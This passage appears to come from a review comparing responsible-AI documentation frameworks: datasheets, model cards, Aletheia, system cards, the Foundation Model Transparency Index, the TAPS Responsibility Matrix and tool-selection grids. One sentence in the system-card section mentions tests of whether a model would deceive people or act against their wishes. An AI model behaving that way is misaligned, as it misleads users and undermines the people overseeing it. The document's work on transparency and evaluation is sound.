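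The three frameworks overlap only partly, even when they cover the same subject. A datasheet would give the share of women in the records, and a model card would give the share of women's deaths that the model missed. Under Aletheia, the team would have to explain how it made sure the data had no unintentional bias. A team could describe the imbalance accurately in a datasheet and still be unable to meet Aletheia's requirement.

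Some information fits naturally in only one of the three. The datasheet has questions about the pay of the people who collected the data and whether the raw records still exist. The model card has a prompt for the decision threshold, which is the predicted risk at which the software flags a patient. A lower threshold would find more of the patients who are likely to die, but would also send doctors to more patients who are not. Only Aletheia deals with retraining nurses, continuous monitoring after launch, and whether doctors might lose the skill of judging risk.

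The guidance also differs on security. *Datasheets for Datasets* includes questions about who hosts and supports the data, but *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) points out that these questions do not specifically address the dataset's security. Aletheia at least requires protection against unwanted access to personal data.

These differences look more like a division of labour than a lack of any common measure. Mitchell and colleagues call model cards "complements" to datasheets and suggest publishing the two together. Gebru and colleagues list model cards as follow-up work. The claim that the frameworks are neither competitors nor collaborators is therefore wrong about datasheets and model cards. The team could attach both documents to its Aletheia worksheet as evidence.

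### How completely people fill in the forms

The forms are useful only if people complete them, and many people leave out the parts that take the most work. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined 100 popular datasets from four online repositories. Information on uses was the most complete, followed by motivation. Information on how the creators collected and processed the data was the least complete, and many datasets had none. The completeness of maintenance information varied widely between repositories, which suggests that a repository's design affects what people write.

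This result is awkward for datasheets because collection and processing are the hardest steps for an outsider to reconstruct. Someone who downloads the heart-failure records could guess their purpose from the columns, but could not work out that the team had excluded patients whose notes were too short.

Model cards have a similar problem. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) found a substantial gap between the original proposal and the cards that developers publish. It introduced a tool that prompts data scientists to fill in the model card as they build the model, particularly the sections on ethics. The prompts may help when data scientists forget to document something, but they are unlikely to help when a company has decided not to disclose it.

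### System cards and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The original model card suits a model with one main task, such as detecting smiles. Foundation models, which can be adapted to many tasks, have no single intended use or error rate. Developers of the most capable ones now publish much longer documents, often called system cards. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, from May 2025, has more than 100 pages. Much of it reports tests of whether the model could help someone build weapons, or would deceive people or act against their wishes. The 2018 model card template has no dedicated section for these tests. However, a system card can still lack information that a model card includes.

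The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the effects of the model after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies and found an average score of 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

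Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models. They were more open about tests of capabilities and risks, the main subject of system cards, but often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the tests. None adequately disclosed how far the training data overlapped with the test questions. This is a serious gap, because a model trained on the questions can get a high score without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

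Some companies also withhold facts that belong at the top of the 2018 template. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

The 17-point fall overstates the decline in openness, since the researchers changed the indicators in 2025 and made several of them more demanding. Some of the decline was real, however. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a transparency report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and the researchers had to compile the information on six of the 13 companies themselves.

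Some disclosure may be shifting from public to private. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. A hospital that wants to use a model might then learn less about it, even if a regulator learns more.

### Selective disclosure

One criticism of voluntary documentation is that writers disclose only what suits them. Mitchell and colleagues largely concede this. They say a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever creates it, and they doubt that standardisation could prevent misleading cards in the near term. They also recommend outside audits and adversarial testing.

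The evidence mostly fits the criticism. Dataset creators write more about what their data is good for than about how they obtained it. In the index, the four companies that mainly sell to other businesses earned about five times as many points on average for disclosing data, labour and computing as the other nine. Business customers may demand this information before they buy, which would give these companies a commercial reason to provide it. But gaps in documentation could also have causes other than self-interest. Describing how a dataset was collected takes more work than describing its purpose, and the person who uploads it may not know how it was collected. The "Unknown" answers for Labeled Faces in the Wild came from people who were promoting datasheets and had no obvious reason to hide anything.

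Defenders can reply that a common form makes omissions visible. Without a question about ethical review, few readers would notice that the face dataset's documentation did not mention one. The same applies to Musiio's missing security review. A fixed list of questions also allows reliable comparisons between companies, which essays on corporate responsibility would not. Wan and colleagues could establish that Anthropic disclosed everything that OpenAI did except its bug bounty for AI problems and its policy on keeping and deleting data.

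This reply seems right, but it works better for the index than for the three frameworks. In the index, outsiders score every company on the same 100 indicators. Gebru and colleagues let creators change the questions and drop those that do not apply, so a reader may be unable to tell whether a question was dropped because it was irrelevant or because it was inconvenient. They have a good reason for allowing this, since they expect teams to write datasheets only if the process fits their existing work. Aletheia is better here because teams are supposed to explain what they leave out, but a company does not have to publish its worksheet.

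Showing that information is missing also does not force anyone to provide it. The index has publicly reported three times what information companies withhold, yet its average score in 2025 was only about four points higher than in 2023.

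## The TAPS Responsibility Matrix: one grid for actors, objects, processes and impacts

The TAPS Responsibility Matrix is a grid of questions about a whole data science project. The questions cover the people involved, how they work and the effects of what they produce, as well as the individual datasets and models that datasheets and model cards describe. Urovi and colleagues built it so that teams could fill it in while planning or reviewing a project, and so that researchers could place the rules of other frameworks on it to find out what each framework leaves out. There is little evidence on how well it helps teams plan or review projects. When researchers use it to compare frameworks, the results depend a lot on debatable choices about which cell a rule belongs in.

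### The sixteen cells

The matrix is named after its four rows: transparency, accountability, privacy and confidentiality, and societal values. Urovi and colleagues define each row as one of the project's relationships. Transparency is the project's relationship to itself, which in practice means the team describes its members, data, methods and expected effects. Accountability is its relationship to the organisation and includes contracts, training and disciplinary procedures. Privacy and confidentiality concern human autonomy, or people's ability to make their own decisions, such as who may see their medical records. The last row concerns society, whose norms differ between countries, change over time and sometimes contradict each other.

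Crossing the four rows with the four scopes gives 16 cells, each with a short definition and a set of prompting questions. The table below gives one shortened question per cell, with the cell's total number of questions in brackets.

| | Actors | Objects | Processes | Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Who is involved in the project? (8) | What licence does the data have? (11) | How do you clean the data? (5) | How might someone misuse the project? (7) |
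| Accountability | Who is responsible for which part of the outcome? (7) | Are you following the data's original permissions? (6) | Are there checkpoints in the process? (3) | Is there a procedure for unintended outcomes? (6) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | Have the human subjects signed a consent form? (3) | Could the outcome identify people indirectly? (12) | Can people withdraw their consent? (6) | Could the project affect people's privacy? (4) |
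| Societal values | In which countries does the work take place? (3) | Do the partners have a data sharing agreement? (5) | Does the analysis affect specific population groups? (5) | Do commercial and public interests conflict? (10) |

That makes 101 questions, or 99 if the two that appear twice are counted once. They are spread unevenly, with 34 about objects but 19 about processes. The cell with the most questions, on the privacy of objects, has separate ones about where the team stores its data, whether the storage is secure, and whether someone could identify patients by combining the model with other resources. Accountability for processes has only three, although its definition includes ethical approval and all the monitoring that keeps a project accurate and lawful.

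The number of questions in a cell is a poor guide to its importance, because the questions differ so much in scope. One question in the appendix is "Is it secure?", which a team could answer in one word. Another is whether all the social values and norms at work in the project agree with each other, which could take several meetings to answer.

The matrix does not supply right answers to its questions. Urovi and colleagues call it a generic framework for thinking about responsibility and do not want it to prescribe what that should look like. *Responsible Data Science by Design*, a page from their institute at Maastricht University, similarly rejects a one-size-fits-all agenda and calls for communities to develop their own. Leaving the answers open makes the grid usable in many fields, but a team could also fill in every cell for a harmful project, so someone still has to judge the answers.

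### Comparison with a RACI chart

The TAPS Responsibility Matrix is a different tool from the RACI chart, which project managers may think of when they hear "responsibility matrix." As UCSF's *Roles and Responsibility Matrix (RACI Chart)* explains, a RACI chart lists tasks down the side and job titles across the top. Each cell is empty or contains a letter. R (responsible) marks the person who does the work, A (accountable) the person who ultimately answers for it, C (consulted) people who give input before a decision, and I (informed) those who hear about it afterwards.

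The most important rule is that each task has exactly one A. Smith and Erwin, in *Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)*, warn that without an A, nobody faces a personal consequence if the task goes wrong. If a task has no R, everyone may wait for someone else to start. They also recommend charting between 10 and 25 activities and using roles instead of names, so that the chart stays valid even if new people fill all the roles.

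The heart-failure team could include a row in a RACI chart for testing the model separately on men and women. A PhD student might be responsible (R), the university's principal investigator accountable (A), a cardiologist consulted (C) and the nurses informed (I). The row would show who does the test, but not why the test matters or what the team should do if the model works badly for women. It would also leave out anyone without a role in the task, including the patients. Urovi and colleagues draw the same contrast, saying that their matrix deals with broader social and ethical responsibilities.

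A RACI chart is much easier to check, however, because a manager can see at once whether each row has an A. A TAPS cell contains free text, so it can look complete while leaving responsibility vague. The published heart-failure example lists who is responsible for each process: nurses support data collection, a postdoctoral researcher trains them, a research assistant and a PhD student look for representative data, and the "whole team" then develops the models and reports the findings. These are all Rs, and nobody has the A for the model. Urovi and colleagues criticise FACT for leaving open who must answer its questions, but their own example leaves much the same thing open.

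A team might use the two tools together, with the TAPS questions to find out what needs doing and a RACI chart to assign each job. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) adapts the RACI idea to AI more directly. It contains a matrix of stakeholder groups and stages in an AI system's life, where each cell is meant to hold a level of responsibility. The researchers left the cells blank because the levels may vary between systems. But they expected some combinations, such as developers and statistical modelling, to carry more responsibility in many systems, and added more interview questions about those.

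### The heart-failure project on the grid

Urovi and colleagues publish answers to 17 of the 101 questions for their hypothetical heart-failure project, with at least one for every cell of the matrix. The partners are Maastricht University's Institute of Data Science and the university hospital. In the first phase, the hospital extracts old patient records and removes identifying details. The institute cleans the data and trains three types of model: logistic regression (a standard statistical method), a support vector machine, and a neural network suited to sequences such as text. In the second phase, the 100-patient trial, one group receives standard care and the other receives standard care plus the model's predictions.

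An ordinary project plan would include most of this, and probably the ethical approval and the data sharing agreement too. It could easily omit the three dangers listed in the answer to the question about misuse. Doctors may rely too much on the model. Some patients may get less care because the model misclassifies them. Insurance companies may reproduce the model or build a similar one, which could affect the premiums of the patients the project most wants to help.

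The insurers are the best example of what the grid adds. They have no task in the project, so there would be no reason to include them in a task-based plan or a RACI chart. They come up only because the grid includes a question about what outsiders might do with the results. The impacts column also records the team's plan to publish openly and share data along FAIR lines, which could help an insurer reproduce the model. Urovi and colleagues do not discuss how the team should weigh openness against this risk.

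The grid also puts inconsistent answers on the same page. The clearest case is anonymity:

- Under transparency of processes, the hospital has anonymised the data.
- Under privacy of objects, the team has replaced patient identifiers with random codes and removed personal fields.
- Under privacy of processes, the cleaning of the documents does not guarantee full anonymity.
- Under privacy of impacts, names may remain in the doctors' notes, so sharing the data without a confidentiality agreement could harm patients' privacy.

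Someone who read only the first answer would be misled, and the mistake could have legal consequences. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data, but it does apply to records that someone could still trace to a patient. A plan with only one line about anonymisation might have left out the fourth answer.

Two other inconsistencies look like mistakes. The answer about side effects is that the team has identified none, because patients receive standard care. But the answer about misuse includes patients who get less care after a misclassification, and half of the trial tests care that is not quite standard. One cell also contains a warning that the findings may not hold for heart-failure patients in general, because hospitals work differently, while the answer in another is that cultural and population bias "are not present". A careful reader can spot both conflicts because the answers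 are close together, but the method has no step for comparing cells, and apparently nobody caught the conflicts before the preprint came out.

The patients in the example are 55% male and 45% female, so there is no severe shortage of women like the one imagined in the FACT and model card examples. The team assumes that this split matches the disease in the local area and plans to check the model's accuracy for each sex. Age is a bigger concern, since 85% of the patients are over 65 and the published answers include no check by age. If the 100 trial patients have a similar age mix, about 15 will be 65 or younger. With two equal groups, only seven or eight of these younger patients would have the model's predictions added to their care, which is far too few to tell whether the model helps people their age.

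### Development and user tests

A working group of ten people chose the main categories. They wanted dimensions that would uniformly "tile the space" of responsible data science, which suggests categories that neither overlap nor leave gaps. They discussed draft descriptions with data scientists in brainstorming meetings and changed some of the wording, such as widening the privacy row to include confidentiality.

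Urovi and colleagues then interviewed six external data scientists from universities and businesses. The interviewees described situations from their own projects, and the researchers found that each one fitted into one of the four rows. The interviewees found the descriptions relevant and coherent, but pointed out shortcomings, such as the need to cover legal liability under accountability. The researchers concluded that the four rows capture all the important dimensions of responsible data science by design.

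This conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Six people can mention only a limited number of situations, and a category as broad as "societal values" can fit almost anything. A harder test would have given several people the same list of situations and checked whether they independently chose the same row for each. The interviews did not cover the four columns, and Urovi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the definitions of the scopes with users.

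The columns needed testing because their boundaries are unclear even in Maastricht's own material. The preprint defines processes as including trials and standard operating procedures, but the heart-failure example lists the trial as an output under objects and describes it again under processes. Maastricht University also lists protocols as objects, though a protocol is arguably both an object and a process, since it is a written document and a procedure to follow. A user would need a rule for such cases, and the definitions do not supply one.

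In the third and most informative test, twenty people at the Institute of Data Science tried to place one of their current projects on the grid. They needed questions to prompt them and directions on which rows, columns and cells to tackle first. The preprint's appendix of questions was the response to the first need, but the preprint contains no recommended order for the cells, so the second need seems to remain.

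The twenty participants were colleagues of the matrix's designers and presumably knew more about responsible data science than most teams would. If they struggled with empty cells, a hospital department would probably struggle more. The preprint has no figures on how long the exercise took, how many people finished it or whether anyone changed a project as a result, and no second test with the questions added. Urovi and colleagues accept that some questions may still be hard to interpret, and they planned focus groups, a web tool and a dictionary of shared terms.

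### FAIR, FACT and Datasheets on the grid

Urovi and colleagues tested whether the matrix could accommodate other frameworks by placing the provisions of FAIR, FACT and Datasheets for Datasets in its cells. Two researchers mapped each framework independently and then compared their choices. The preprint gives two slightly different accounts of how disagreements were handled. In one, the group discussed them. In the other, the aim was to leave them unresolved and record them as signs that either the matrix or the framework being mapped was ambiguous.

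That second approach could have produced the most useful result in the paper, namely a list of the provisions that two informed people put in different cells. The preprint contains no such list and no measure of agreement. A standard measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

FAIR's 15 sub-principles ended up in four cells, with three in one cell and four in each of the others. If two people assigned sub-principles at random in those proportions, they would agree on about 25% of them. If they actually agreed on 12 of the 15, or 80%, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.73. This example is hypothetical, and the real kappa could be much higher or lower. Without the real kappa, a reader cannot tell whether the final map reflects the frameworks or the outcome of a discussion.

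#### FAIR

The final map puts 11 FAIR sub-principles under objects and four under processes. Urovi and colleagues conclude that FAIR has nothing on actors or impacts and nothing on privacy and confidentiality. Several of the placements are open to question, though:

| FAIR sub-principles | Cell in the preprint | Another cell that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and rich metadata (F1–F3) | Transparency of objects | None obvious |
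| Searchable index (F4) | Accountability for objects | Transparency of objects |
| Retrieval by an open protocol (A1, A1.1) | Transparency of processes | Accountability for objects, which includes availability |
| Logins and permission checks (A1.2) | Transparency of processes | Privacy of processes, which includes security protocols |
| Metadata that outlives the data (A2) | Transparency of processes | Accountability for objects |
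| Shared formats and vocabularies (I1–I3) | Accountability for objects | None obvious |
| Licence (R1.1) | Societal values of objects | Transparency of objects |
| Provenance (R1.2) | Societal values of objects | Transparency of objects or accountability for objects |
| Detailed attributes and community standards (R1, R1.3) | Societal values of objects | Transparency of objects, at least for R1 |

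The placement of FAIR's provenance rule is the hardest to defend. Urovi and colleagues put it under societal values with the other three reuse rules, because reusable data can be an asset. By that reasoning, almost any improvement to a dataset could go there. Yet the definition of the transparency cell for objects begins with describing their "detailed provenance", and the accountability cell includes the question "What is the provenance of the data?" If the rules on attributes, licences and provenance moved to transparency, FAIR would have only one rule left under societal values.

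The placement of the permission checks in A1.2 matters even more, because the finding that FAIR ignores privacy depends on it. The definition of the privacy cell for processes includes security protocols, and a login procedure is an ordinary security measure. If A1.2 moved there, FAIR would have a rule in every row. Urovi and colleagues could fairly reply that A1.2 only requires a protocol that allows permission checks "where necessary", without requiring anyone to protect anything. FAIR certainly offers patients little protection by itself. But the finding then depends on a judgement about how much a rule must do to count as a privacy rule, and readers could not infer that from an empty cell on a map.

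The finding about actors and impacts is stronger, because no FAIR sub-principle deals with people's roles or the effects of using data. Michel Dumontier, a founder of FAIR, also co-authored the matrix, so the mapping was not an independent assessment. But he and his colleagues reported large gaps in FAIR, so favouritism towards it is unlikely to explain their findings.

#### FACT

All four FACT questions went into the impacts column. Fairness is under societal values, confidentiality is under privacy, and accuracy and transparency are both under transparency, which leaves accountability empty. Urovi and colleagues describe the fit as loose and say the accuracy question was the hardest to place.

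FACT does not seem to be only about impacts. Its questions concern the answers that data science produces, but the technical work behind them consists of steps in an analysis, such as rebalancing the training data or correcting for multiple tests. The matrix defines such steps as processes. The appendix's objects column also includes a question about whether the project's models and results directly reveal personal information, which is very close to FACT's question about giving answers without revealing secrets. FACT could therefore go in the impacts, processes or objects column, depending on whether the mapper looks at the aim, the method or the product.

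#### Datasheets for Datasets

Urovi and colleagues find that Datasheets covers the transparency row very well but leaves some other cells empty, including the privacy of actors. They suggest that this gap may not matter much if creators have removed identifying information from the dataset, but their own heart-failure team cannot guarantee that it has done so.

The cell for the privacy of actors may not be empty anyway. Its definition gives informed consent as an example, and Datasheets has a question about whether people consented to the collection and use of their data. But the matrix has almost the same question under processes, and it mentions consent in two cells for actors, as a signed form under privacy and as an example of a formal agreement under transparency. Whether Datasheets covers the privacy of actors therefore depends on which of these three cells consent belongs in.

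The other gap that Urovi and colleagues report is the social impact of objects, which they describe as unexplored. But Datasheets includes a question about whether a dataset's composition or collection could lead to unfair treatment of people or groups, and what future users could do about it. This question is clearly about social impact, though someone mapping Datasheets to the matrix might classify it as information about the dataset and put it under transparency.

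Using Datasheets to evaluate the matrix is also somewhat circular, because five of the matrix's privacy questions repeat questions from Datasheets almost word for word, including those on notifying people, obtaining consent and withdrawing it. Borrowing good questions is a sensible way to build a tool, but these questions were bound to fit, so they are weak evidence that the matrix can accommodate frameworks its designers had not used.

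### Overlaps and gaps between the cells

The matrix's cells overlap, and many issues in the appendix appear in more than one. The question about terms and conditions for using the data or algorithm appears under the transparency of objects and again, in nearly identical words, under the transparency of impacts. The question about procedures for conflicts between legal and ethical positions appears twice under accountability, once for actors and once for impacts. Missing data comes up under both transparency and accountability, and privacy and societal values each have a separate question on a data protection impact assessment.

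Urovi and colleagues anticipate this criticism and say that cells may look redundant, but the answers can differ with the combination of row and column. This is sometimes true. For a conflict between law and ethics, the first answer could describe the hospital's general procedure and the second this project's. Their argument is much less convincing for the terms and conditions, where the heart-failure team would probably paste the same paragraph twice.

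Repetition mostly wastes time when a team fills in the grid. It does more damage when researchers use the grid to map frameworks, because they draw conclusions from the empty cells. If a rule could go in three cells and the researchers choose one, the other two may look like gaps in the framework. A whole column that nothing in the framework could plausibly fill, such as the actors column for FAIR, is more reliable evidence of a gap than a single empty cell.

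The grid also has gaps. Most surprisingly, none of its 101 questions is about how often the model is wrong. Two questions cover the quality of the data and several concern bias, but the heart-failure team could answer them all without disclosing how many deaths its model failed to predict. A model card would include that figure. The grid's definition of actors includes contractors on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, but unlike Datasheets, the grid has no question about what they earn.

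However, the matrix is unusually broad in some areas. It includes questions on a project's energy use and on toxic or non-recyclable materials, which none of the three mapped frameworks has. It also has three questions on commercial interests and how they relate to the public interest. A hospital planning to sell its heart-failure model would find the questions on commercial interests more useful than anything in FAIR.

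### Penalties and AI agents

The matrix has no row or column for penalties. The accountability row covers an organisation's own disciplinary procedures. One question concerns protection against lawsuits for data scientists, users and organisations, and another concerns whether laws such as the GDPR protect the data. No question covers which authority could punish a breach or how large the fine might be. One question in the last cell concerns the data protection impact assessment, which Urovi and colleagues describe as obligatory under the GDPR in the Netherlands. The estimate of environmental impact, two questions later, has no such note. A team could not tell from the grid alone which items are legal duties backed by fines and which are optional.

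Urovi and colleagues left AI systems out of the actors column because they are not legal persons, but American states are now considering conflicting proposals on that status. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposal to give an AI agent its own legal entity, which could sign contracts, own property and be sued within a supervised trial scheme. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports on a bill to confirm that AI cannot be a person or serve as a shield from criminal liability. If both became law, similar AI agents might belong under actors in Delaware and under objects in Kentucky.

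Legal status may be the wrong test for this column, because software can do work that a team needs to assign and supervise, whether or not the software can be sued. *HADA* (2025) includes a RACI chart for a tool that makes loan decisions. Business managers keep control of strategy and data scientists have technical responsibility, but automated services issue the decisions and log the audits. Without those services, the chart would not show that software does some of the most sensitive work.

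Including AI systems creates the opposite danger, that people blame the software when something goes wrong. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) addresses this by separating doing the work from accepting the risk that remains. Only an identifiable person or institution with the formal authority to refuse that risk can accept it. The TAPS matrix could do something similar by adding AI systems to the actors column and requiring a named person next to each one. This would also help with the vague "whole team" answer in the heart-failure example.

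### Evidence from a similar tool

Nobody seems to have published a later use or evaluation of the matrix, though the journal version has had only two years to spread. For now, the evidence for the matrix comes from its designers' own tests.

The closest evidence comes from the Data Ethics Canvas, a single page of prompting questions from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit. For *Brokering Ethics*, Worth, Panagiotidou and Simperl interviewed 22 of its users in early 2025. Seven worked at the institute itself, and many of the others promoted the tool within their organisations, so the sample probably favoured it. All 22 said it had helped identify at least some ethical issues. One had seen technical staff with no interest in ethics start to think about it during data analysis.

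Some users had stopped a project because the exercise showed it was too risky, while others had gone ahead because they found ways to deal with their concerns. But people who ran workshops often did not know whether anyone had acted on the results, and nobody described a formal evaluation of whether the tool had led to change. Follow-up depended on individuals with the expertise and authority to push for it. One user said the Canvas identifies a potential harm but "doesn't link to the enforcement work".

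The TAPS matrix would probably face the same problem, and another caused by its length. Several users liked the Canvas because it fits on one page, and one was put off by the idea of a playbook because of the reading involved, but some found workshops of one to three hours too short for a proper assessment. Worth and colleagues suggest that there may be a trade-off between detailed guidance and participation, and the matrix, with its 101 questions, strongly favours detail. It does cover some things the Canvas lacks, such as environmental impact, which one user said was missing.

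Urovi and colleagues also suggest using the matrix as a "responsibility register", a document that a team updates throughout a project, like a list of risks. This may be its most promising use, because the team would return to its answers after the first workshop. At least one Canvas user already adds ethical issues to a risk register as projects progress. The heart-failure team's register would list the possible misuse by insurers with an owner and a review date, neither of which appears in the published grid.

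## Two other grids: frameworks sorted by user, tools sorted by role and stage

Urovi and colleagues sort frameworks by subject matter, such as privacy or the effects of a project. People choosing a framework often start from their own job instead. A hospital manager looks for something written for managers, and a data scientist looks for something that helps with patient records. Two American research groups have built grids for such readers. *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks* (Narayanan and Schoeberl, 2023) sorts about 40 frameworks by who can use them and what they focus on. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) sorts 226 tools by the role and the stage of an AI system's life that they address.

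Both grids had predecessors. Morley and colleagues (2020) classified tools for developers by ethical principle and lifecycle stage. Ayling and Chapman (2022) labelled 39 frameworks and tools by stage, who applies them and who uses the results. Kuehnert and colleagues say Ayling and Chapman's work is perhaps the closest to their own, but that nobody had comprehensively sorted tools by both role and stage.

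### The CSET matrix

Narayanan and Schoeberl published their matrix at CSET in June 2023. It covers what they call process frameworks, meaning qualitative guidance that sets out systematic, actionable tasks, such as documenting a dataset or carrying out an impact assessment. To be included, a framework also had to be free, openly available and mainly about putting responsible AI into practice within an organisation.

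The search started from three documents: Datasheets for Datasets, Model Cards, and FactSheets (IBM's proposal that suppliers declare the properties of their AI services). Narayanan and Schoeberl went through the works these three cite and the 50 most-cited works that cite them. They also searched eight AI newsletters from January 2021 to June 2022 for the word "framework" and took suggestions from colleagues. All three starting documents are documentation forms, so the search probably found more frameworks of that kind than a neutral search would have.

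The matrix leaves out lists of principles, technical tools, regulation, standards from bodies such as ISO, and frameworks for technology other than AI. Of the five documents the heart-failure team received on its first day, it includes only Datasheets and Aletheia. A team that relied on the matrix alone would miss the GDPR, the only one of the five it could be fined for not following.

The matrix has a row for each of two kinds of user. Development and production teams include engineers, data scientists, product managers and domain experts. Governance teams usually include executives, owners and board members. The columns show a framework's focus, which can be an AI system's components (such as data and models), its lifecycle stages, or characteristics such as fairness and privacy. A framework can have more than one focus, so there are seven possible combinations and 14 cells:

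| Focus | Development team | Governance team |
|---|---|---|
| Characteristics | 5 | 9 |
| Components | 4 | 0 |
| Lifecycle | 0 | 7 |
| Components and lifecycle | 3 | 5 |
| Components and characteristics | 2 | 4 |
| Lifecycle and characteristics | 0 | 2 |
| All three | 0 | 4 |

Characteristics are the most common focus among the 45 entries. Narayanan and Schoeberl attribute this to their signalling power and to how easily an organisation can endorse a value without acting on it. They suggest that anyone planning a new framework should consider focusing on components or the lifecycle instead.

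#### The empty cells

Four of the 14 cells are empty, and Narayanan and Schoeberl explain two of them. Breaking an AI system into components requires more technical knowledge than a governance team usually has, so no governance framework deals only with components. Building, changing or removing a system may need management's approval, so lifecycle frameworks are all for the governance team. A reader who needs a framework for an empty cell can combine existing ones, look for new ones or write one.

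This advice makes the gaps in the development row sound worse than they are. The development frameworks contain only tasks for developers, but most of the governance frameworks include some of these too. A few management tasks seem to be enough to put a framework in the governance row. A developer who wants guidance organised by lifecycle stage would find no frameworks in the development row, but she would find seven in the governance row, most of which probably include tasks for her.

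The columns have unclear boundaries too. The risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is organised around functions that are not tied to particular stages. Narayanan and Schoeberl still classify it under lifecycle because organisations can carry out the functions at various stages. Many frameworks about fairness or privacy could be classified under lifecycle for the same reason. The brief explains how the search worked but does not measure whether two people would have put the frameworks in the same cells.

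#### A data scientist chooses a framework

In one of the brief's use cases, a data scientist wants to document the datasets behind a machine-learning model. The people closest to the model usually do the documentation, so she looks in the development row. She wants something that covers data and emphasises the design phase, so she chooses the column for components and lifecycle. These two choices narrow 45 entries to three, and she picks Datasheets for Datasets.

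One of the other two is about testing groups of autonomous agents, so the data scientist can rule it out quickly. The third, *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, is a serious alternative to Datasheets. An appendix to the brief compares the two stage by stage. Both cover a dataset's design, creation and maintenance, but *Towards Accountability* also has a testing stage, while Datasheets has a distribution stage. She could choose the one that fits her needs or use both.

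Comparing frameworks stage by stage is more useful than comparing their cells, because two frameworks can share a cell and still do different things. *From Reflection to Repair* (2026), a review of dataset documentation tools, found that the tools' differing goals and concepts fragment the value of documentation and hold back standardisation. Stages do not always match one to one. In another of the brief's comparisons, the "specification" stage of one framework covers all of the "commissioning" stage and part of the "model building" stage of another.

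Another use case concerns a lawyer writing data protection policies. She belongs to neither team, so the matrix has no row for her. The brief suggests that she use Aletheia, from the governance row, to prepare questions for the engineers, and then consult the development frameworks for technical detail. The advice is sensible, but it relies on knowing what Aletheia contains, because its cell is labelled only "governance" and "characteristics".

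### The Carnegie Mellon review

Kuehnert and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguish frameworks, which set out what an organisation should aim for and why, from tools, which set out how to do it. They count Datasheets as a tool, although Narayanan and Schoeberl call it a framework.

They combined search terms such as "responsible", "governance" and "auditing" with "AI" and then with "machine learning", and collected the top 100 papers for each combination from Scopus and Google Scholar. After removing duplicates, they had 1,313 papers. They then dropped the many papers about using AI for something else, such as auditing company accounts, which left 416. Five of these were earlier reviews, including those by Morley and by Ayling and Chapman, so the team also considered every tool in those reviews. A final round of screening produced the 226 tools.

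To pass the screening, a tool had to offer a concrete method, such as code or a questionnaire. Kuehnert and colleagues rejected advice as general as "organizations should consider fairness" and tools that were too narrow, such as those for a single type of model at one stage. They also rejected tools for governments, and tools with a vague audience, such as "AI practitioners", if they could not work out a role or stage.

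One of the paper's main conclusions is that it remains unclear who should use a tool and when. The problem is probably worse than the grid suggests, because the rule about vague audiences excluded the tools that were vaguest on this point. Narayanan and Schoeberl instead included many frameworks that named no audience, and assigned one based on the tasks. This lets more frameworks in, but a framework's place in the matrix may not match the audience its authors intended.

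#### Roles, stages and coder agreement

The grid has six roles. In the heart-failure project, the leaders would include the hospital's executives. Designers turn a clinical need into a technical problem, developers prepare the data and train the model, and deployers check the model in practice and fit it into the hospital's existing systems. The doctors are end-users, and the patients belong to the "impacted communities".

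The nine stages are value proposition, problem formulation, data collection, data processing, statistical modelling, testing, validation, deployment and monitoring. Value proposition means deciding whether AI would be better than the current way of working. Testing checks that the software runs correctly, and validation checks that the model is accurate and fair enough to deploy.

Kuehnert and colleagues labelled each tool by the stages it addresses, which may differ from the stages at which people use it. They give the example of Model Cards, which address the statistical modelling stage, though an end-user might read them after deployment.

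Two of the researchers independently labelled a small subset of the tools. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha was 0.883 for stages and 0.824 for roles, so the researchers' disagreement was about 12% and 18% of what chance would predict. That is good agreement, and neither the TAPS mapping nor the CSET matrix comes with a comparable figure. However, the paper does not give the size of the subset, and the researchers labelled the remaining tools individually. They also compared their labels for whether a tool had been validated, but they report no alpha for those.

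Despite the high agreement, the paper may still contain mistakes elsewhere. Its table of validated tools includes one of the five earlier reviews, which is a survey of tools and not obviously a tool itself.

#### Who the tools are for

The main percentages cover only the 82 tools with some evidence of validation. Of these, 78.0% (64 tools) address developers and 53.7% address designers. Only 18.3% address leaders, 11.0% end-users and 9.8% (eight tools) affected communities. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a tool can address several roles.

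The middle of the lifecycle has the best coverage. Between 47.6% and 59.8% of the validated tools address each of the five stages from data collection to validation. Fewer address problem formulation (32.9%), monitoring (26.8%), deployment (23.2%) and value proposition (17.1%). No validated tool helps end-users with the value proposition, and only one helps affected communities with it, Microsoft's Community Jury, which brings community members into decisions about a technology. If the heart-failure patients wanted a say in whether the hospital should build the model, they would have almost no validated tools to choose from.

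Kuehnert and colleagues go further, arguing that current tools let end-users and communities act only after deployment, when the harm may already have happened. One of their examples is a method for detecting whether a developer trained a model on someone's texts. But their table lists five tools for communities at the problem formulation stage and only two at the monitoring stage.

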